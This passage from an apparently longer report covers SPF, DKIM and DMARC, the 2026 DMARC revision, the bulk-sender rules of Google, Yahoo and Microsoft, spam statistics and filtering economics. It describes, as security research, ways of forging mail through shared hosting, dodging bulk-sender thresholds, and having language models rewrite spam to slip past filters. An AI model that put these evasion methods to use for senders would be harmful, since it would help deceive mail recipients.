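The `p` value is the owner's preference for how receivers handle messages that fail. `none` means the owner has expressed no preference. `quarantine` means the owner considers the messages suspicious, and receivers usually put them in the spam folder. `reject` means the owner considers them unauthorized. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) stresses that the receiving company still makes the final decision.

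The `rua` value is the address where participating receiving companies send regular summaries of the mail they have seen under the domain's name and whether it passed. These reports can reveal forgeries and legitimate services that the owner had forgotten about.

### Two messages from the same spammer

Suppose a spammer buys the domain `pillshop.example`, publishes an SPF record that permits a rented server, and sets up DKIM. The spammer sends one message that pretends to come from a bank and another that openly comes from the pill shop:

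| | Forged bank message | Pill shop message |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting server | 203.0.113.9 | 203.0.113.9 |
| Envelope address | bounce@pillshop.example | bounce@pillshop.example |
| Visible From address | alerts@bank.example | offers@pillshop.example |
| SPF | Pass for pillshop.example | Pass for pillshop.example |
| DKIM | Pass for pillshop.example | Pass for pillshop.example |
| Match with From domain | No | Yes |
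| DMARC | Fail | Pass |

The forged message passes SPF because the server is on the pill shop's list. It fails DMARC because neither check verified that the message came from `bank.example`. If the bank's policy is `reject`, the receiving company has good reason to refuse the message. If the bank has no DMARC record, DMARC does not apply and the forgery may get through.

A shop's legitimate newsletter can fail DMARC in the same way if the mailing company uses only its own domain for the envelope address and the signature. The shop can fix this by letting the mailing company sign with a key for the shop's domain.

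The pill shop message passes everything, and this is the correct result, because the spammer is authorized to use the spammer's own domain.

### What a receiver can do with a pass

Herr and Levine point out that a DMARC pass shows only that the domain's owner authorized the use of its name. It does not show whether the message is spam. But once a mailbox provider knows that a domain is genuine, it can judge new messages by how recipients reacted to earlier ones from the same domain. It can also avoid blaming a bank for messages that other people sent in the bank's name.

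A bad domain reputation does little harm to a spammer with a supply of new domains. Spammers replaced their website domains within days, and they could discard sending domains just as quickly. Established companies' domains are more stable, and Kitterman expected domain reputation to be more accurate than the reputation of internet addresses because domains in general are likely to be more stable than addresses.

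A good reputation is harder to replace if receivers are cautious with unfamiliar domains. Suppose a provider accepts only 1,000 messages from a new domain on the first day and doubles the limit each day if few recipients complain. A sender would need ten days of good behavior to reach a million messages a day. A spammer could avoid the wait by using 1,000 new domains at once, but at 50 cents each they would cost $500, several times what it cost to deliver a million messages in 2008 (about $80).

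Authentication also makes impersonation harder, although DMARC protects only the exact domain. It does not stop someone from registering a similar-looking name or from writing a bank's name next to an unrelated address. Herr and Levine describe this second trick, the display name attack, as increasingly common. Making impersonation harder has little effect on pharmacy spammers, because a shop can sell pills under its own name. Phishing, in which criminals pose as a trusted organization to obtain passwords or account details, depends much more on a convincing address.

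### SPF records that permit too many servers

SPF is only as strict as the list that the domain's owner publishes. Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck (2023), in *Lazy Gatekeepers*, checked 12.8 million domains between January and May 2023 and found that 56.5% had an SPF record. About a third of these permitted fewer than 20 IP addresses, but 34.7%, or about 2.5 million domains, permitted more than 100,000.

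The researchers had expected most domains to need only a few dozen sending servers. Nearly all the very long lists came from `include` entries for large providers. Microsoft's entry covered 491,520 addresses and appeared in the records of 2.46 million domains. Google's covered 328,960 and appeared in 1.42 million. The 34.7% figure is therefore probably too low. It corresponds to about 2.5 million domains, which is possible only if almost every domain that used Google's entry also used Microsoft's.

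A long list is not necessarily dangerous if the provider lets customers send mail only from their own domains. To test whether providers did this, the researchers rented space from five web hosting companies for about 30 euros in total. They then sent themselves messages using the domains of other organizations that permitted the same hosts.

This worked at four of the five companies, and the forged messages passed SPF for 26,095 domains, including those of banks, health insurers and political parties. If the attacker put the same domain in the From line, the message would pass DMARC too, because the domains would match.

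| Hosting company | Addresses permitted | Domains open to forgery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 177,168 | 24,959 |
| 2 | 514 | 713 |
| 3 | 2,052 | 264 |
| 4 | 3,074 | 159 |
| 5 | 672 | 0 |

One company accounted for 96% of the affected domains, and five companies are too few to estimate how common the problem is. The researchers also had to choose companies that accepted foreign customers without restrictions. But the comparison shows that the number of permitted addresses is a poor guide to the risk. The second company permitted only 514, fewer than the fifth, yet its customers could forge mail in two ways.

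Czybik and colleagues recommend that hosting companies block outgoing connections on port 25 from shared web space, much as Brazil's internet providers did for home connections. Customers would then have to send mail through the company's own server, which can check whether each account may use the domain it claims.

Spammers can also write broad records for their own domains. The researchers found 39 domains that explicitly permitted every address in IPv4, the older and still dominant numbering system. The records of many less popular domains, mostly ending in .top, included blocks of 16.8 million addresses. The study does not show who used these domains, but a botnet operator could use such a record to make mail from infected computers pass SPF.

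### Forwarding and mailing lists

Some legitimate mail fails authentication because it takes an indirect route. Herr and Levine give the example of a bank customer who uses an alumni address that forwards mail to another mailbox. The final receiving server sees a connection from the university, which is not on the bank's SPF list, so SPF fails. If the university replaces the envelope address with its own, SPF passes, but for the university's domain instead of the bank's. A DKIM signature usually survives forwarding, so domains with a policy of `reject` should not rely on SPF alone.

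Mailing lists are more difficult because many change the message, for example by adding a footer, which invalidates the signature. If the author's domain has a policy of `reject`, other subscribers' mail providers may refuse the message. The list software may then treat those subscribers' addresses as invalid and remove them from the list.

Herr and Levine report that mailing list messages are frequently rejected when the list leaves the From line unchanged, though they give no rate. List software has adapted by putting the list's own address in the From line, sometimes with the author's address encoded in it. The message then passes DMARC, but the recipient no longer sees the author's real address in the usual place. Engineers have worked for a decade on ways to avoid this, but none is widely used.

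### Policies left at "none"

A domain owner who is unsure about these problems can sensibly start with a policy of `none` and read the reports to see which legitimate mail would fail under a stricter policy. But receivers must not change how they handle mail because of a `none` policy, so a domain that stays at `none` gets little protection from it.

The adoption figures below count every DMARC record, whatever its policy, so they set an upper limit on the share of domains that had asked receivers to act on failed checks. Among the million most popular domains, the share with a DMARC record rose from 0.5% in 2014 to 11.9% in 2022 and 22.6% in 2023, according to studies that Czybik and colleagues compare with their own. The last increase may be partly due to a change in how the researchers chose the domains. In the full sample of 12.8 million domains, the share was 13.6%.

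### The revised standard of 2026

DMARC began as an industry consortium's project and lacked the formal backing of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that maintains the main email standards, when its specification appeared in 2015. Serious work on a revision, known during development as DMARCbis, began after 2019. *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) reports that the IETF published the revision on May 20, 2026. The core protocol is now a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's formal standards process, and two companion documents cover reporting.

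The basic mechanism and the format of the records are the same, but several details have changed:

- Receivers used to consult a separate list to work out whether two domains belonged to the same organization. They now search for DMARC records in the DNS, moving up from the full name toward endings such as .com, with a limit on the number of lookups.
- Owners can set a separate policy for subdomains that do not exist, which forgers sometimes invent.
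- Owners can no longer ask receivers to apply a policy to only a percentage of failing messages. Most receivers had not applied intermediate percentages accurately. A simple test setting replaces this option.

The revision also forbids receivers from refusing a message solely because of a `reject` policy. If they have no other information, they must treat the message as they would under `quarantine`. Domains whose users might post to mailing lists should not publish `reject`. Those that still want to should first test the effects for at least a month at `none` and another month at `quarantine`.

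Herr and Levine doubt that this will change much, because few receivers or domain owners have followed similar advice. The working group also discussed removing SPF from DMARC, which would have dealt with over-broad lists, but could not agree. For a while, receivers with old software and those with new software may also differ on whether two domains belong together.

### Why owners were slow to adopt it

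An SPF record can take a few minutes to write. A strict DMARC policy takes much more work, because the domain owner has to find every service that sends mail in its name and correct those that fail. Herr and Levine warn that an organization may need many months of reports before it can be sure it has found every service. If it misses one, the invoices or password resets sent by that service may not reach their recipients.

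A strict DMARC policy mostly benefits people other than the domain owner. It protects recipients from forged messages and somewhat reduces the filtering mailbox providers have to do. The owner gains mainly if criminals would otherwise have impersonated its domain. Suppose setting up the policy costs a small company $3,000, saves the company $500 and saves everyone else $10,000. The company has no financial reason to do it, although the total benefit is more than three times the cost.

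The original consortium's members fit this explanation. They included PayPal, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase, whose customers are obvious targets for phishing, and mailbox providers such as Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. These companies could expect to keep much of the benefit themselves.

Mailbox providers also had reason to delay requiring authentication. In 2023, a provider that refused all mail from domains without a DMARC record would have blocked more than three quarters of the million most popular domains. Many of those domains send little mail, but the provider would still have lost a lot of messages that its users wanted. As long as providers accepted unauthenticated mail, a company could reach its customers without setting up authentication.

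SPF's complexity was another obstacle, and some domain owners set it up incorrectly. Czybik and colleagues found errors in the SPF records of 211,018 domains. Thousands of owners had typed `ipv4` instead of `ip4`. The hosting company Bluehost recommended a record that needed 14 DNS lookups, although the limit is 10, and 68,347 domains used it. Such mistakes can last for years if most mail still arrives.

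Telling owners about their mistakes achieved little. The researchers sent 111,951 notifications in May 2023, and two weeks later 3.3% of the errors had gone. Even this probably overstates the effect, and most of the improvement might have happened anyway. The researchers did not write to owners whose only problem was a missing record, such as an `include` entry pointing to a domain without SPF, but errors of that type still fell by 2.9%, compared with 3.6% for the types they did write about.

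Domain owners needed a reason to authenticate their mail other than concern for other people's inboxes. A large mailbox provider could give them one by making authentication a condition of delivery, as the largest providers eventually did for bulk senders.

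## How Google, Microsoft and Yahoo came to set rules for senders

If a mailbox provider has enough users, senders will change their systems to keep reaching those users. Google and Yahoo began requiring authentication from bulk senders in 2024, and Microsoft followed in 2025.

### Who receives the mail

A domain that accepts email normally publishes an MX record, a DNS entry that names the server that receives its mail. Counting the providers named in these records gives a rough measure of each company's share, but the records can mislead. The record for gsipartners.com named a server under the firm's own domain, although the server was Google's. The record for beats24-7.com led to an address in Google's network, but an email security company was using that address.

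Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2021), in *Who's Got Your Mail?*, therefore looked at how the servers identified themselves when a scanning service connected to them. They used the most reliable evidence available for each server, in this order:

1. The security certificate, if a major browser would trust it.
2. The name in the server's greeting, which the operator can set to anything.
3. The name in the MX record.

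They also checked doubtful cases among the large providers by hand. In a test on 1,200 domains, the method gave a wrong or uncertain answer for 21. MX names alone identified the right provider for only 79 of 200 domains in the hardest group.

The main sample was 93,538 domains that stayed on a list of the million most popular websites from June 2017 to June 2021. Over those four years, Google's share rose from 26.2% to 28.5% and Microsoft's from 7.9% to 10.8%. The share of domains running their own mail server fell from 11.7% to 7.9%, and more than a quarter of those that stopped moved to Google or Microsoft.

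*Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) gives a longer series, based on DNS records for the top million domains. Among domains that receive mail, the share running their own server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026. Google received mail for 21.8% and Microsoft for 16.8%. The next largest named provider, the security company Proofpoint, had 1.9%.

Berezin's 22.4% is almost three times the share that Liu and colleagues found five years earlier, probably mainly because Berezin's count relies on MX names, which make a firm like gsipartners.com appear to run its own server. The figures from before 2022 also come from a different list of popular sites. The true share is therefore likely lower than 22.4%, but both studies show a decline.

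### Domains and mailboxes

Google and Microsoft have smaller shares when the count includes less popular domains. *State of Email DNS 2026* (Rob, 2026) covered 30.3 million registered domains with mail servers and found that 12.0% used Google and 9.6% used Microsoft. Many small businesses use the mailbox that came with their web hosting. The hosting company GoDaddy was the largest mail provider in Liu and colleagues' random sample of .com domains, with 29.0%.

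The trend also depends on the sample. W3Techs' *Historical quarterly trends in the usage statistics of email server providers* (2025) shows that Gmail's share of all websites fell from 19.2% in October 2022 to 16.8% in November 2025, while Microsoft's rose from 12.4% to 13.4%. Google's share is much higher among the most popular sites. It handled mail for 33.2% of the top 1,000 in August 2025 (W3Techs, 2025).

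All these figures count each domain once, whether it has one mailbox or billions. Gmail.com is therefore a single domain in the count, although Gmail has 3 billion users, according to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*. Surveys of people produce very different shares. In a Statista survey of 1,249 Americans aged 18 to 64, which Mr Branding (2025) describes, 75% used Gmail, 31% Yahoo and 25% Outlook or Hotmail.

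| What was counted | Date | Google | Microsoft | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domains that stayed popular for four years | June 2021 | 28.5% | 10.8% | Liu and colleagues |
| Random .com domains | June 2021 | 9.4% | 5.8% | Liu and colleagues |
| Top million domains, those receiving mail | July 2026 | 21.8% | 16.8% | Berezin |
| Registered domains with mail servers | May 2026 | 12.0% | 9.6% | Rob |
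| All websites | Nov. 2025 | 16.8% | 13.4% | W3Techs |
| American users, who could name several services | 2025 | 75% | 25% | Mr Branding |

The sender rules cover only mail to personal accounts, such as gmail.com and outlook.com addresses. They don't cover mail to companies that pay Google or Microsoft to handle email for their own domains. A provider's importance under the rules therefore depends on how many people or mailboxes it serves, not how many domains. Yahoo accounted for only 0.6% of the random .com sample, but almost a third of the Americans surveyed used it.

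### What a refused sender loses

The shares in the Statista survey add up to 182% because many people use more than one service. If a shop's mailing list were split in the same proportions, about 41% of the addresses would be at Gmail, and about 72% at Gmail, Yahoo or Microsoft. If all three refused its mail, the shop could no longer reach most of its list.

A sender can't switch to another mailbox provider, because the recipient chooses it. Only Google can deliver a message to a Gmail address, so the sender has to meet Google's conditions or persuade each customer to provide a different address. By contrast, a pill seller who lost an account at one bank could look for another bank, and a botnet operator could rent another server.

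A mail provider needs no court order or complaint from a brand owner to set rules for senders, because it is deciding what its own servers will accept. Its main risk is that users will miss mail they wanted and switch to a competitor. That risk is smaller when the largest competitors adopt the same rules.

### The rules of 2024 and 2025

Google had already tried a weaker rule. In 2022 it began to require some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail, and the number of unauthenticated messages that users received fell by 75%, according to Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. That post, dated October 3, 2023, announced stricter conditions for bulk senders from February 2024. Yahoo joined the announcement. The conditions were:

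- **Authentication.** The sender must set up SPF and DKIM and publish a DMARC record, though a policy of `none` is enough. The domain in the From address must match the one that SPF or DKIM has verified.
- **Unsubscribing.** Recipients of marketing messages must be able to unsubscribe with one click, and the sender must act on the request within two days.
- **Complaints.** The share of messages that users report as spam must stay below 0.3%, and preferably below 0.1%. At 0.3%, a sender of 10,000 messages a day could afford fewer than 30 complaints.

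Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Google adds up the messages from all of a domain's subdomains, and a domain that reaches the threshold once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. Yahoo sets no fixed number. Mailgun, which sells email services, cites a Yahoo director's advice that any organization that regularly sends mass mail should consider itself a bulk sender.

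Microsoft announced its own rule on April 2, 2025, in *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (Puneeth, 2025). From May 5, domains sending more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer addresses had to pass SPF and DKIM and have a DMARC record, again with `none` as the minimum policy. Once a domain reaches the threshold, every message with that domain in the From address must pass, according to Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com*. If Microsoft applies this strictly, the rule also stops criminals from forging a large sender's domain, even if the domain's own DMARC policy is `none`.

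### How enforcement tightened

Google introduced the penalties gradually. It first returned temporary errors, which tell the sending server to try again later, then began to reject some of the mail that did not comply. In a May 2024 version of its guidance, Google put off enforcing the DMARC and unsubscribe conditions until at least June.

In November 2025, Google warned that it was increasing both temporary and permanent rejections. The requirements had not changed, but Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) inferred that Google's enforcement had until then been "piecemeal and selective". DMARCguard's *Gmail & Yahoo Bulk-Sender Readiness* reports, without giving a source, that Yahoo also moved to permanent rejection in early 2026. By January 2026, Spam Resource's *Email Deliverability in 2026* (2026) was advising newsletter senders to treat the requirements of Microsoft, Apple, Gmail and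 Yahoo as one set.

The penalties still differed by condition in August 2026. Google could refuse a bulk sender's messages, or put them in the spam folder, if they failed SPF or DKIM or if the From address did not match. The listed penalty for exceeding the complaint limit was milder, as the sender only lost access to Google's help with delivery problems until its complaint rate stayed below 0.3% for seven days in a row. Complaints also made it gradually harder to reach the inbox, starting at a rate of 0.1%.

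Only the complaint limit directly measures whether people want the mail. A spammer can meet the authentication condition in an afternoon.

### Fewer unauthenticated messages, but not necessarily less spam

Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* repeats Google's figures for the first year. Gmail users were sent 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65%, and 50% more bulk senders followed good security practices. If the 265 billion and the 65% cover the same period, unauthenticated messages fell from about 408 billion to 143 billion.

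That is a large change in how people send mail, but the figures do not show how much of the drop was spam. A newsletter or pill advertisement that used to arrive without authentication counts toward the 265 billion once its sender sets up SPF and DKIM, although the recipient still gets the same message.

The drop is also small compared with what Gmail filters out. A fall of 265 billion messages in a year is about 0.7 billion a day. In 2023, Kumaran said that Gmail blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day, which is about 20 times as many.

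Spammers have ways around the new conditions. A spammer who sends a million messages a day to Gmail can stay below the bulk threshold by spreading them over slightly more than 200 domains, though Gmail still filters each message. A mail operator described another method on the NANOG mailing list (2025). The spammer gets a plausible sender to send one message containing spam, then resends it unaltered to a huge number of people, and the original signature remains valid.

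Before the rules, authentication revealed little about a message. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (Luo, Young and colleagues, 2024) found that 10.4% of the phishing messages delivered to companies in January 2020 passed DMARC, compared with 30.0% of the clean messages. A provider that refused every message without a pass would have blocked 70% of the clean mail. As more honest senders authenticate, the lack of a pass becomes a better reason to suspect a message, but a pass is still weak evidence that the sender is honest.

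### DMARC records that ask for nothing

Independent counts confirm that many more domains now publish DMARC records. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) shows that the share among the top 1.8 million domains rose from 29.1% in 2023 to 47.7% in 2025 and 52.1% in early 2026. EasyDMARC sells DMARC services, but Berezin's separate series also steps up when the 2024 rules came in. The error notices that researchers sent to domain owners in 2023 had far less effect.

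Most of the new records are weak. Berezin counted 458,467 DMARC records in July 2026. In 46.9% of them, the domain owner asked receivers to quarantine or reject all failing messages. About 90,700 domains, or one in five, had published the shortest possible record, which sets the policy to `none` and gives no address for reports. Such a record meets the mailbox providers' requirements, but it doesn't stop forgeries or help the owner find out about them.

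The share of records with a strict policy had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in the previous 30 days. *The state of email infrastructure* (2026) counted 431,133 records on January 1, so the total was growing by roughly 4,000 a month. At that pace, the number of domains with strict policies hardly changed in those 30 days, while the number with weaker ones kept rising. The falling share therefore does not mean that owners were abandoning strict policies.

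The figures are better in other samples. The Internet Society examined about 99,300 leading domains in 2026 and found that 58.1% had a DMARC record, and 64.0% of those had a strict policy. Valimail (2026) reports that the share of domains with strict policies rose from 35% to 42% during 2025. The plateau is therefore clearest in Berezin's broader sample, which includes many less popular sites.

The most likely cause is that Google, Yahoo and Microsoft all accept `none`, as DMARCguard points out. Microsoft defended this in a reply to a reader, saying it wanted to move toward stricter authentication without major disruption to email. A stricter order can work in a smaller setting. In 2017, the US government told its civilian agencies to reach a policy of `reject` within a year. *The Coverage Gap* (2026), which compares several countries, reports that the share of agencies using DMARC rose from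 about 14% to over 91% in 18 months, and later to over 99%. But the government could give its agencies orders, and it did not have to worry about millions of small businesses.

### Mail that no longer arrives

The rules have also blocked mail that people wanted. In July 2025, a reader commenting on Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* described buying event tickets with an address on a personal domain, which had forwarded mail to an Outlook.com mailbox for more than 20 years. The confirmation arrived, but the messages needed to verify the address and reset the password did not. When the reader added a Gmail address to the forwarding, the next password reset message reached Gmail but not Outlook.com.

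Another reader replied that forwarding services should replace the envelope address with their own, and that large senders should sign their mail with a matching DKIM key. These changes would solve the problem, but the ticket buyer controlled neither the seller's mail system nor the forwarding company's. The buyer also could not tell that a message had been lost, because the rejection notice goes back to the sending side. A third person reported on the Microsoft page that Outlook had refused an important message from a journal, although a collaborator had received the same message through Gmail.

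Microsoft has exempted business customers from the rule for now, saying their "complex mail flows" can break DMARC. Consumers who forward mail have a similar problem but are not exempt.

Senders who had followed the rules could also have their mail refused. Postmastery's *Email Deliverability Insights, Tips & Monitoring Strategies* reports that on June 17, 2025, Microsoft began refusing mail from several large senders, mostly in France, over DKIM failures, although the senders had set up SPF and DMARC correctly.

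People who run their own mail servers have a different problem. Sean Kamath, who runs two for family members, commented on Berezin's article that Google usually marked the family's mail as spam and that Hotmail claimed the server was on a blocklist. Berezin replied that the blocklist in such cases is almost always Microsoft's internal one, and that requests for removal sometimes get no answer or a standard one.

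A family server sends far fewer than 5,000 messages a day, so the bulk-sender rules are not the cause of its delivery problems. The more likely cause is that large providers have little history by which to judge it. These accounts are anecdotes and don't show how much legitimate mail goes missing, but they suggest one reason why domain owners give up their own servers. When owners do so, the large providers' decisions become more important.

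### Private rule-making

Google, Yahoo and Microsoft are private companies, but the conditions they set now affect almost anyone who sends mail in bulk. Google gave senders about four months' notice. Microsoft gave them 33 days, and on April 29, six days before its conditions took effect, it changed what it would do with messages that didn't meet them.

BetaNews' *Microsoft cracks down on bulk email with strict new Outlook rules* (2025) reported on May 5 that Microsoft was rejecting such messages instead of sending them to the junk folder. Yet Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* describes the junk folder as the first step and rejection as a possible second. In March 2026, Microsoft was still telling senders in a notice that rejections would begin "shortly". Senders could reasonably have been unsure which penalty applied.

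Google can change its conditions just as easily. In March 2026, Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* required forwarded messages to carry ARC headers, in which each forwarder records the results of earlier authentication checks. By August, Google had dropped the requirement. Its support staff consider delivery problems only for bulk senders that already meet every condition, so a sender who disputes a condition has little recourse.

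The companies can reasonably defend the conditions, which they based on open standards that anyone can use. The minimum DMARC record is a single line of text. Voluntary adoption had also been slow. A government could have imposed similar conditions with more consultation, but its rules would have applied only within its borders, whereas a condition for reaching Gmail applies to senders everywhere.

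Liu and colleagues found that 65% of the popular Brazilian domains in their sample used Google or Microsoft for email, and American authorities can compel both companies to hand over data. In China and Russia, local providers such as Tencent and Yandex have a much larger role, so the American companies' rules for senders probably matter less there.

### Phishing from networks too large to block

Large mail providers can set conditions for small senders much more easily than they can penalize a large network that sends some abuse. Luo and colleagues studied this problem using more than 800,000 phishing messages and 4 billion clean ones, received by companies using Microsoft's business mail in three separate months between January 2020 and January 2021. The security company Barracuda supplied the data, and its software identified the phishing messages.

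Three networks, two belonging to Amazon and one to Microsoft, sent 31% of the phishing and about 60% of the clean mail. By these shares, there was roughly one phishing message for every 10,000 clean ones. A company that blocked the three networks would have lost most of its legitimate mail and removed less than a third of the phishing.

Fewer than 50 of the phishing messages came from the published addresses of the mail servers that handle ordinary Gmail and Outlook mailboxes. Luo and colleagues suggest this is because Google and Microsoft limit how much account holders can send and stop them from forging the From address. Much of the abuse came instead from rented cloud servers. One such server at Amazon sent 1,324 phishing messages under 388 sender addresses within a short period in January 2021.

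Smaller networks were easier to block, but attackers did not use them for long. About 40% of the phishing came from networks where phishing made up at least 2% of the mail, and many of these belonged to legitimate hosting companies. There were 132 networks that reached that share in at least one of the three months, but only nine reached it in all three. Attackers seem to have moved on, as spammers did when they lost a web host.

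The data show that a cloud company is better placed than the recipient to stop this kind of abuse, because Amazon can close the sending customer's account, while the recipient can only accept or refuse mail from Amazon's addresses. The data cannot show whether the 2024 rules reduced phishing, since they are older than the rules and cover mail to businesses, which the rules leave out.

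## What the interventions achieved compared with filtering

A decline in spam can mean that spammers send less, that less reaches inboxes, or that victims lose less money. These do not always happen together. Better filters may keep spam out of inboxes while spammers send more to compensate, and a fraudster who switches from email to text messages reduces email spam without reducing fraud.

### Spam as a share of email

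The longest public records come from two companies that sell filters, Symantec and Kaspersky. M3AAWG, an association whose members include internet providers and mailbox companies, published a third set of figures. All three give unwanted messages as a percentage of email:

| Year | Symantec | Kaspersky | M3AAWG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 81.2% | | |
| 2009 | 87.7% | | |
| 2010 | 89.1% | 82.2% | |
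| 2011 | 78.6% (January) | 80.3% | |
| 2012 | | 72.1% | 87.7–88.8% |
| 2013 | | | 87.1–89.9% |
| 2014 | | | 90.1–90.2% (first half) |
| 2015 | 53% | | |
| 2017 | 54% (first half) | 56% | |
| 2023 | | 45.6% | |
| 2024 | | 47.3% | |
| 2025 | | 45.0% | |

Symantec's yearly averages up to 2010 appear in Symantec (2008), Dark Reading's *MessageLabs '09 Report* and a post by the SANS Internet Storm Center. Its later averages are in SecurityWeek's *Global Spam Declines to Lowest Level Since March 2009* (2011), a Symantec threat report and Symantec's *Email Threats 2017* (2017). Kaspersky's averages come from its bulletin for 2012, Bisson (2018), Security MEA's *The Hidden Dangers Lurking In Your Inbox*, Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2024* and Kaspersky (2026). Statista's *Spam share of global email traffic 2011-2023* (2024) republishes Kaspersky's data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

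Both companies benefit from alarming numbers because they help sell filters. Symantec also collected its data mainly from customers with filtering products, as Infopackets' *Symantec* points out. People with a bad spam problem are more likely to buy such products. News coverage can add errors too. TechRadar's *Help! We're drowning in email spam, it's about to get worse* reports that 90% of email is spam, but the security company behind the figure had found 858 million spam messages among 7.2 billion, or about 12%.

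Estimates of the share of email that is unwanted vary widely with the counting method. Microsoft put it at 97% in the second half of 2008, according to Pinsent Masons, which is about 32 unwanted messages for every wanted one. Symantec's figure of 81.2% is equivalent to about four.

M3AAWG's figures cast doubt on whether spam fell after 2012. The number of "abusive" messages per mailbox rose from 5,577 in the first quarter of 2012 to 9,099 in the second quarter of 2014, based on data from network operators with about 400 million mailboxes. M3AAWG (2014) counted each connection that an operator refused as one abusive message. A security company may never see such messages if its customer's mail server refuses them first, which could explain part of the difference between security companies' figures and M3AAWG's. The group of participating operators could also change over time.

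A percentage can also make a large decline look small. Kaspersky's figure of 82.2% in 2010 means there were 4.6 spam messages for each legitimate one. The 2025 figure of 45.0% means there were 0.8. Spam's share of email fell by less than half, but the ratio of spam to legitimate mail fell by 82%. Growth in legitimate mail may explain some of that drop.

### Why spammers sent less

Symantec's volume figures show more clearly when the decline happened. The company detected 230 billion spam messages a day in July 2010, according to Scientific American's *Spam Hits Lowest Point Since 2008*. By March 2011, just before the raid on Rustock, volume was about 52 billion a day, and a week later it was 33 billion. If Symantec counted the same way throughout, about 90% of this decline came before the raid. The campaign of complaints that closed merchant accounts began later, in November 2011.

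Part of the earlier decline came around New Year, when volume fell from 80.2 billion to 33.5 billion messages a day within two weeks. Dark Reading's *Spam now accounts for 78.6 percent of all email traffic* links this to a pause by three botnets and to unrest among pharmacy spammers. A Symantec analyst thought the closure of SpamIt was partly responsible. If so, spammers' loss of a major customer may have mattered more than the loss of Rustock's servers. But SpamIt's owners had closed it themselves, and volume had partly recovered by March.

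Kaspersky gave most of the credit for the decline in 2012 to better filters, and some to DKIM signatures. It noted that the share of spam it measured had been higher in 2010 and 2011, when the authorities were shutting down command servers and pharmacy programs. Kaspersky sells filters, so it had a commercial interest in this conclusion. Brand owners were also getting merchant accounts closed through complaints in 2012, which could also explain the decline. Edwards and colleagues tentatively linked the second break in their data, in June 2012, to that pressure.

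Kaspersky also attributed the decline in spam to cheap advertising elsewhere. It estimated that an advertiser paid at least $4.45 for each click from spam, at $150 per million messages, but only $0.10 for a click on Facebook. The estimate implies about 34 clicks per million messages, close to the 30 visits per million in the Storm experiment. Sellers of fake luxury goods were already moving to social networks, so their spam was migrating rather than declining, a possibility that Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013) raised.

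### What reaches the inbox

The evidence that filtering achieved the second outcome is much stronger. In 2023, Kumaran wrote that Gmail stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. If both figures describe the same mail, at most about 15 million unwanted messages a day got through, or one every 200 days for each of 3 billion users.

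This seems surprisingly low, and Kumaran did not explain how Google counted the spam that its filters missed. The count may leave out newsletters that users never asked for. Kumaran also gave no rate for legitimate messages blocked by mistake, and M3AAWG did not try to estimate one. That rate is needed to judge a filter, because one that blocked all mail would stop 100% of spam.

The Storm experiment is an older but more independent check. In early 2008, before anyone disconnected McColo or complained to Visa, Gmail and Yahoo kept out almost all of the botnet's pharmacy messages in the researchers' test accounts.

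When a filter is this good, even a large takedown makes little difference to the inbox. Suppose a takedown cuts the spam sent to Gmail by a third, from 15 billion messages a day to 10 billion. At a block rate of 99.9%, the spam reaching inboxes falls from 15 million messages a day to 10 million. If the block rate then slipped to 99.85%, it would return to 15 million. The actual benefit is probably even smaller, because much of the spam that disappeared with McColo was the kind that blocklists already caught.

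Mail companies save work when spammers send less. Google's *2008* (2009) reports a 70% drop in spam after McColo went offline, measured on a business filtering service that handled more than 2 billion connections a day.

The growth of large mailbox providers probably helped filters because it put more evidence in one place. Suppose a spammer writes to a million addresses, 410,000 of them at Gmail, and one recipient in 1,000 reports the message. After the first 10,000 copies, Google has about ten reports and can block the other 400,000. A company with 50 of the addresses will probably get no reports, so it cannot learn much from its own mail, but it can buy a filter from a firm that pools data from many customers.

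### How filtering raises the cost of a sale

Filters also affect how much spam is worth sending. Suppose one in 10,000 people who find a pill advertisement in their inbox buys something, the affiliate earns $49 per sale, and delivery costs $80 per million messages:

- If filters stop 98% of the messages, the affiliate must send 500,000 for each sale. Delivery costs $40, which leaves a profit of $9.
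- If filters stop 99.9%, the affiliate must send 10 million. Delivery costs $800, so each sale loses $751.

The affiliate breaks even when filters stop about 98.4% of its messages. Above that rate, sending more messages increases the loss. A spammer with a cheaper way to send can still profit under stricter filters, which is one reason botnets were so useful.

Pressure on card payments makes the same filter more effective. If higher processing fees lead the program to cut the commission from $49 to $30, an affiliate who made $9 per sale at a block rate of 98% now loses $10 per sale. It is hard to divide the credit between the two approaches because they can make spamming unprofitable together when neither would alone.

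Closing a merchant account also affects sales that spam filters cannot prevent. A customer who finds a pharmacy through a search engine instead of spam still needs to pay.

### Spam written by AI

Language models make it easier to vary the wording of a message, which is one of the oldest ways to get past a content filter. Researchers at Columbia Engineering, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda estimate that AI now writes over half of spam, but only about 14% of messages that impersonate a colleague or business partner.

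The lead author said that attackers mainly use AI to improve their writing and have not changed their strategies. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that they also seem to test different wordings to see which get past defenses.

Older filters can miss spam that a language model has rewritten. Researchers who tested this got up to 73.7% of rewritten spam past SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, compared with at most 0.4% when they only swapped words using a dictionary. Each rewrite cost 0.17 cents, or $1,700 per million. This is more than 20 times the 2008 price of delivery, so rewriting every message would be too expensive for a pill seller. But if the spammer sends each version to 1,000 people, the cost falls to $1.70 per million messages sent.

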